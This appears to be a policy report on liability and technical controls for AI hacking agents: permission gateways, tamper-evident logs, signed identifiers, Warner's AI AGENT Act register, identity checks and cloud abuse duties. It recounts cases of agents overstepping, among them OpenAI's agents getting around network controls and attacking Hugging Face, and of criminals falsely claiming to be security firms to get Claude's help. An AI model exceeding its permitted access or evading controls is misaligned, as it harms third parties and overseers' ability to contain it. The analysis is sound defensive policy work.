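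The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley proposed earlier with the Democrat Dick Durbin, divides liability between developers and deployers more clearly. A deployer becomes liable if it substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it contrary to its purpose, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The testing firm did neither when its agent overstepped by accident, so the hosting company would have to pursue the developer under that bill, even if the testing firm, not the developer, had been careless.

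In the first case, neither proposal would do much to deter the criminal, who is already breaking the law. Both would give the victim someone solvent to sue, which would help a hospital whose attackers are abroad and anonymous. But they could also make developers pay for crimes they took sensible steps to prevent, unless courts applied the safeguards test carefully.

Ohm would go further than the senators on some harms. LaCasse reports that Ohm proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. The Act already allows civil claims, so the proposal would change little unless it also dropped the requirement of human intent. Ohm also wants strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for serious injuries and deaths.

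Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that someone who keeps a tiger and doesn't lock the cage is responsible for what it does, though he hesitated to call AI models tigers. American courts usually hold a tiger's owner liable even if the cage was locked, because keeping such an animal is dangerous however careful the owner is. That is a precedent for the strict liability Ohm proposed, under which victims wouldn't have to argue about what OpenAI's staff knew in June. But his proposal wouldn't have applied to Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt.

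### Innovation, open models and security research

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about losing to China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind, and Rick Scott of Florida made a similar argument. Liability raises costs, and a threat of prison could make companies avoid useful tests of dangerous abilities. But that doesn't mean they should pay nothing for break-ins. If OpenAI benefits from its tests, it is hard to see why Hugging Face should pay when they go wrong. A standard of reasonable care would still allow research that companies isolate properly.

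Prison for negligence is harder to defend, because criminal law normally reserves severe punishment for people who knew they were doing wrong or taking a serious risk. Bailey also doubts the case for rewriting the CFAA, since such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. A special rule for agents could produce odd results, such as putting a careless agent developer on trial when a careless developer of ordinary software would face at most a lawsuit.

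Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to worry about liability, because they know that their models can hack and that users can remove the refusals. If reasonable measures have to keep working after release, no open-weight developer could comply. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, which they say strengthen defence and transparency. Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubts that they do. A court could avoid effectively banning open models by asking whether the developer tested the model's hacking ability and weighed the results before publishing it. Most of the burden would still fall on American developers, because the law would be hard to enforce against their Chinese rivals.

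Security researchers have complained for years that the CFAA is too broad, and Bailey helped to write the policy that steers federal prosecutors away from good-faith research. The Senate bill could revive some of the researchers' concerns. Anyone who builds a penetration-testing agent knows that it can hack, and so meets half of the test for developers' liability from the start. An exemption for good-faith research would help, but it would have to exclude criminals who call themselves researchers, as the operators of the 2025 spying campaign did. Written permission from the target's owner is the most practical way to tell the two apart. The testing firm could show a court the clinics' signed authorisation and its list of blocked addresses, but a volunteer who publishes a free hacking framework has no client to sign anything and can't control which systems people use it on.

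## Rules that would apply to the agent itself

Courts can order someone to pay after an agent has broken into a stranger's network. Rules for the agent itself could prevent the break-in, or at least help the victim find out whose agent it was. They would bind the people who build agents, run them or supply services to them, most of whom owe no such duty under the EU AI Act. So far these rules are mostly guidance or proposals:

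| Measure | Who would carry the duty | Status | Does it work if the person running the agent won't cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | Agent provider and deployer | Mostly guidance | No |
| Records of tool calls | Agent provider and deployer | Law for some uses, otherwise guidance | Only if another company keeps a copy |
| Agent identifiers | Deployer | Guidance, with standards in development | No |
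| Registration | Agent provider | A US bill for consumer agents, and Chinese law for some public AI services | No |
| Identity checks for hacking functions | Model provider | Company policy | Yes, for hosted models |
| Action against abuse | Cloud and network companies | Some general law | Yes, if the attacker needs a company that complies |

Criminals won't limit or register their own agents, so limits and registration mainly prevent accidents. Identity checks and duties on cloud companies can also hinder criminals, because they apply to businesses whose services criminals need.

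### Limits set outside the model

A permission limit is a checkpoint between a tool call and the action it requests. The imaginary testing firm could set one up like this:

1. The clinics sign a list of the systems that the agent may attack and the dates of the test.
2. The firm turns the list into rules for a gateway, a separate program that all the agent's traffic has to pass through.
3. The gateway compares each tool call with the rules. It allows a scan of the clinics' server and blocks a login to the hosting company's.
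4. The gateway records the blocked call and alerts an employee, who can ask the hosting company for permission.

The agent may still find the hosting company's password, but it can't use it.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives detailed advice on such limits. It recommends blocking a forbidden tool in software instead of telling the model not to use it. Under the framework, agents should get only the access they need, for a limited time, and nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

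One of IMDA's case studies describes an agent with tight limits. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses the agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists which staff records the agent may use and the most it may pay out. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent works with reference codes and never sees salaries or bank details, so an attacker who hijacked it couldn't make it reveal them.

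An agent's tasks are predictable in payroll but not in hacking. In a draft NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to restrict an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. For a penetration test, a reasonable answer is to restrict the targets and let the agent choose its methods. This can be difficult to enforce because many websites can share one server and one numerical address. A gateway that checked only the address might let the agent attack other sites on the clinics' server, so the firm would have to check site and account names too.

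The barrier also has to withstand the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in software that OpenAI ran for them. A second, independent barrier might have stopped them. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

People can decide the cases the rules don't settle. The DRCF wants clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for approval. Asking before every tool call is unrealistic. If an agent makes 500 calls and a person spends 20 seconds on each, the reviews take nearly three hours, and the person will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change a request, since a very low rate may mean they approve everything.

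Dayos, a software company in another of the Singapore case studies, sorts IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether human review is practical. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. The agent needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. An agent should never log in to a stranger's system on its own under those criteria, because nobody can undo the copying of patient records.

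A criminal who writes their own scaffold can leave the limits out, whether the model is hosted or open-weight. The model's developer could restrict the few tools that run on its own servers, such as web search, but the rest run on the criminal's computers. Limits help against criminals when potential victims adopt them. The AI vendor that kept live API keys in its sandbox could have done so.

### Records of tool calls

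A useful record shows the time, the agent, the model version, the tool, the details of the request, the result and any human approval. The firm should store it where the agent can't change it. To reveal tampering, the logging software can add to each entry a hash of the previous one (a short code calculated from its text). If someone alters an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

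Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their intent as well as their actions. OpenAI's agents left written reasoning, which helped outside investigators work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. But IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so a record of actions is better evidence.

A log prevents harm only if a person or monitoring software reads it in time. A reviewer at Dayos checks a sample of the agent's automatic actions every two weeks, which is often enough for password resets but far too infrequent for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A firm that runs hacking agents would need software that monitors the log continuously and pauses an agent as soon as it acts outside its permitted targets.

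Some logging is compulsory. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. In Britain, the data-protection regulator's rules require traceable logs, according to the DRCF. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The law predates today's agents and doesn't single them out, but a company that offers an agent as an online service in China would struggle to argue that it doesn't apply.

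The privacy objection to logs is serious. A full record of the clinics' test might contain patients' files, and anyone who stole the log would get them all in one place. The firm could reduce this risk by recording that the agent opened a patient database and how many rows it read, without copying the rows. An investigator would then know less about what the agent took, but the entry would still show that it had exceeded its permission.

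If the firm's agent got into the booking site, the hosting company could use the log to see what to repair. A criminal's log helps others only if investigators recover it, as they did after the Mexican breach. When the model is hosted, the developer may also have a copy of the requests. If a criminal runs an open-weight model themselves, the only other traces are on the victims' machines and with the companies that carry the traffic.

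### Identifiers that lead to a responsible person

The hosting company needs to know whose agent broke in before it can use the firm's log, and an identifier could provide that information. The firm would give its agent a secret cryptographic key and publish a matching public key under the firm's name. The agent's software would sign each request with the secret key, and any service that received the request could check the signature and contact the firm.

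Services commonly control what an agent is allowed to do, as distinct from identifying who is responsible for it, by issuing tokens that grant limited access. OAuth, a standard for such tokens, is already part of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording whether the agent is acting for itself or for a particular user. It acknowledges that present systems don't work well with agents that start other agents or serve several people with different permissions.

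To address these problems, NIST began a programme in February 2026 on agents' security, identity and ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes listening sessions for finance, health care and education. Much of the work is applying old standards properly. NIST wrote in a post on agents' security that many of the challenges "have plagued identity management systems for decades". By October it was publishing design principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

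The identity project covers companies' own agents on their own systems. Booth and colleagues leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work, and the testing firm's agent would be one of these to the hosting company. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains more broadly that NIST's safety playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

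Other groups are trying to make agents' identities work across different companies. In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) mentions the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in, and GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers. The OpenID Foundation (2026), another standards body, told NIST that the identity infrastructure agents depend on "is still maturing".

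An identifier would help most when the firm running the agent follows the rules. The firm's gateway could sign everything the agent sent, and a hosting company that noticed an intrusion could telephone the firm within minutes. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents a week before OpenAI's staff realised the agents were theirs. A signature might have avoided that delay, but only if the agents' traffic still passed through the signing software. That is doubtful, because the agents had already got around OpenAI's network controls.

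Criminals have no reason to sign their agents' requests. If they signed with a key stolen from a company, the signature would lead investigators to an innocent firm, as stolen API keys already do. A service could refuse every unsigned agent, but it would first have to distinguish agents from people.

Identifiers also raise a privacy problem, because websites could use them to track a person's agent across services. The issuer could use codes that hide the owner's name, and reveal the name only under a court order. Booth and colleagues also ask whether an identity should last for only one task, which would make tracking harder. Either option would delay a victim who needs to know quickly who owns the agent. For agents that carry hacking tools, it seems fair to require a company name that anyone can see.

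### Registration and the AI AGENT Act

A public register would give victims one place to look up an unfamiliar identifier. The main American proposal is Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the register as a way to establish human ownership of agents. But Warner's main concerns are competition and consumers, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from his office. The bill would require large platforms to give agents chosen by their users access through a special interface.

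The discussion draft of June 2026, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, sets out how the register would work:

1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agent uses a platform's interface. The FTC may let providers vouch for themselves.
2. The FTC or an approved certification body evaluates the registration within 180 days.
3. The agent must protect its user's data, follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and keep real-time records.
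4. A platform can shut out an agent whose provider hasn't registered, or one that repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity.
5. The FTC can remove a provider from the register for breaking these duties, and can seek fines that count each affected user as a separate violation.

These rules protect the agent's user and the platform but do little for third parties. The draft covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers, which almost certainly excludes the company that hosts the clinics' booking site. The agent's records go to its user, who can order the provider to delete them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill as introduced doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser or specify who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. An agent also doesn't need a special interface to break into a computer.

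One provision would make it clearer who is responsible when agents with different owners work together. An agent would need its user's specific permission to pass the user's authority to another company's agent, and the second agent would take on the same duties. But the rule wouldn't stop the testing firm's agent from persuading the hosting company's agent to issue a password, because the clinics had no authority over the hosting company's system to pass on.

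China already makes some AI providers register. Its 2023 rules require companies to file details of their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public generative AI services that can influence public opinion. An agent sold to the public could fall under these rules, but they mainly cover what a service tells people. They would not apply to a private hacking agent.

Congress could instead create a register for agents that have hacking tools, whichever systems they enter. The testing firm would list a person who could stop its agent at any hour. Criminals wouldn't register, but prosecutors could charge someone with running an unregistered agent without proving that the person intended a particular break-in. This would matter most for careless operators, since a thief caught with stolen files is already fairly easy to charge.

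**The cost to small firms.** Warner's draft treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist with a home-made shopping agent would have to register before using the interface. Self-certification would keep registration cheap but prove little. Independent certification would be stronger evidence, but it would cost more. If it cost $24,000, that would be $2,000 per employee at the twelve-person testing firm and $2 at a company with 12,000 employees. Regulators could require outside audits only for agents with dangerous tools, and let small firms rely on a gateway that a supplier has already had certified. The testing firm would still need some kind of audit, but it is reasonable to expect a business that attacks networks to pay for one.

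### Identity checks for customers who want hacking functions

A model's developer can restrict hacking functions to customers who prove who they are, what work they do and whose systems they are authorised to attack. These customers get a version that refuses fewer requests, while other customers get one that refuses to write exploits. Anthropic and OpenAI already vet organisations before giving them access to some of their most capable models, but they do so as company policy rather than as a legal requirement.

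This measure most directly affects criminals who use hosted models. The operators of the 2025 spying campaign told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and the attacks went ahead. A developer that checked this claim could have asked for company records, a named employee and the targets' written permission. Because criminals also steal approved accounts, the developer would have to keep checking after it granted access.

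The testing firm would pass the check, but its agent could still get into the booking site unless the developer also required a gateway. The check would not affect a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model. Another bill in Senator Mark Warner's package, the SAFE AI Act, would ban software designed to circumvent AI safety controls, according to his office. The bill is mainly about AI-generated sexual images, but a court might apply the ban to tools that remove an open-weight model's refusals. Researchers use similar tools to test safeguards, so they would need an exemption.

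Identity checks will also turn away honest testers. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 1% are criminals. A check that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of the others would stop 90 criminals and turn away 495 legitimate applicants. Most of those 495 would probably be small firms and independent researchers, because they have the shortest track records.

The developer could let rejected applicants appeal, and accept a client's signed authorisation in place of a long track record. Without any checks, developers usually refuse everyone. A check that recognised Hugging Face as the victim could have let the company use Claude to investigate the attack.

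### Duties on cloud and network companies

A criminal with an open-weight model still needs computers and an internet connection. The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so many users rent servers. A duty to act on abuse would require the companies that supply these services to

- know who their customers are
- accept reports from victims at any hour
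- investigate quickly and suspend a server that is attacking others
- preserve the evidence.

The cloud company wouldn't have to work out whether a person or an agent was responsible. A network company can notice a scan of thousands of targets, like the one Anthropic's research model ran, without reading the contents of the traffic.

General law already covers part of this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to accept reports of illegal content, and a host that knows about such content and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability. Legislators mainly had posts, files and goods for sale in mind, so the law fits an attack from a rented server less well. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide internet access to check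 their customers' real identities, including those of customers who direct hacking agents.

These duties would help in all three cases. If the testing firm's agent entered the booking site, the hosting company could ask the firm's cloud supplier to pause it. A criminal who used a hosted model could lose both the model and the servers. The criminal with an open-weight model could lose the servers. This measure is the only one of the six that can stop such a person without their cooperation, but it works much less well against someone who owns the hardware or rents it from a company in a country with no such duty. Identity checks matter here too, because without them a suspended customer could open another account the same day.

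Quick suspensions cause mistakes. A penetration test looks like an attack to an outsider, so a cloud company in a hurry might cut off the testing firm halfway through a job. The firm could send the cloud company the clinics' signed authorisation before the test begins. Where possible, the cloud company should block only the suspicious traffic, because the same server may be doing something important for someone else.

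Customers may also fear that cloud companies will start reading their data. Lawmakers can limit the duty to complaints and traffic patterns. The Digital Services Act already bars governments from imposing on hosts a general obligation to monitor what their customers store or send.

### How guidance could become binding

Singapore has a voluntary framework for AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA revised the framework within months, using comments from more than 60 companies, and few legislatures could have changed a statute so quickly. The weakness is that companies don't have to comply, although they remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework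 For Agentic AI*. The dental clinics could bind the testing firm to parts of the framework by writing them into its contract. A court might also treat such guidance as evidence of what a careful company does, which would help a hosting company that sued for negligence.

British regulators rely on existing law. The DRCF's four members agree that it applies to agents, though the DRCF stresses that its paper isn't policy. One member, the Competition and Markets Authority, tells traders in its guidance to review their agents' performance regularly and correct problems promptly, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, whether a person or an agent was responsible. That protects the customers of a business that uses agents, but it wouldn't help the owner of the booking site, who isn't a consumer.

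In the EU, technical standards can have legal force. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing standards to support the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching requirement. The standards are delayed, and the testing firm won't have to follow them even when they are finished, because its agent isn't high-risk.

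The EU could close that gap without putting every agent on the high-risk list. It could require any business that runs an agent with hacking tools to keep a written list of targets, enforce it outside the model, and record blocked calls. The law could leave the gateway's technical requirements to a standard, which engineers could update without waiting for legislators.
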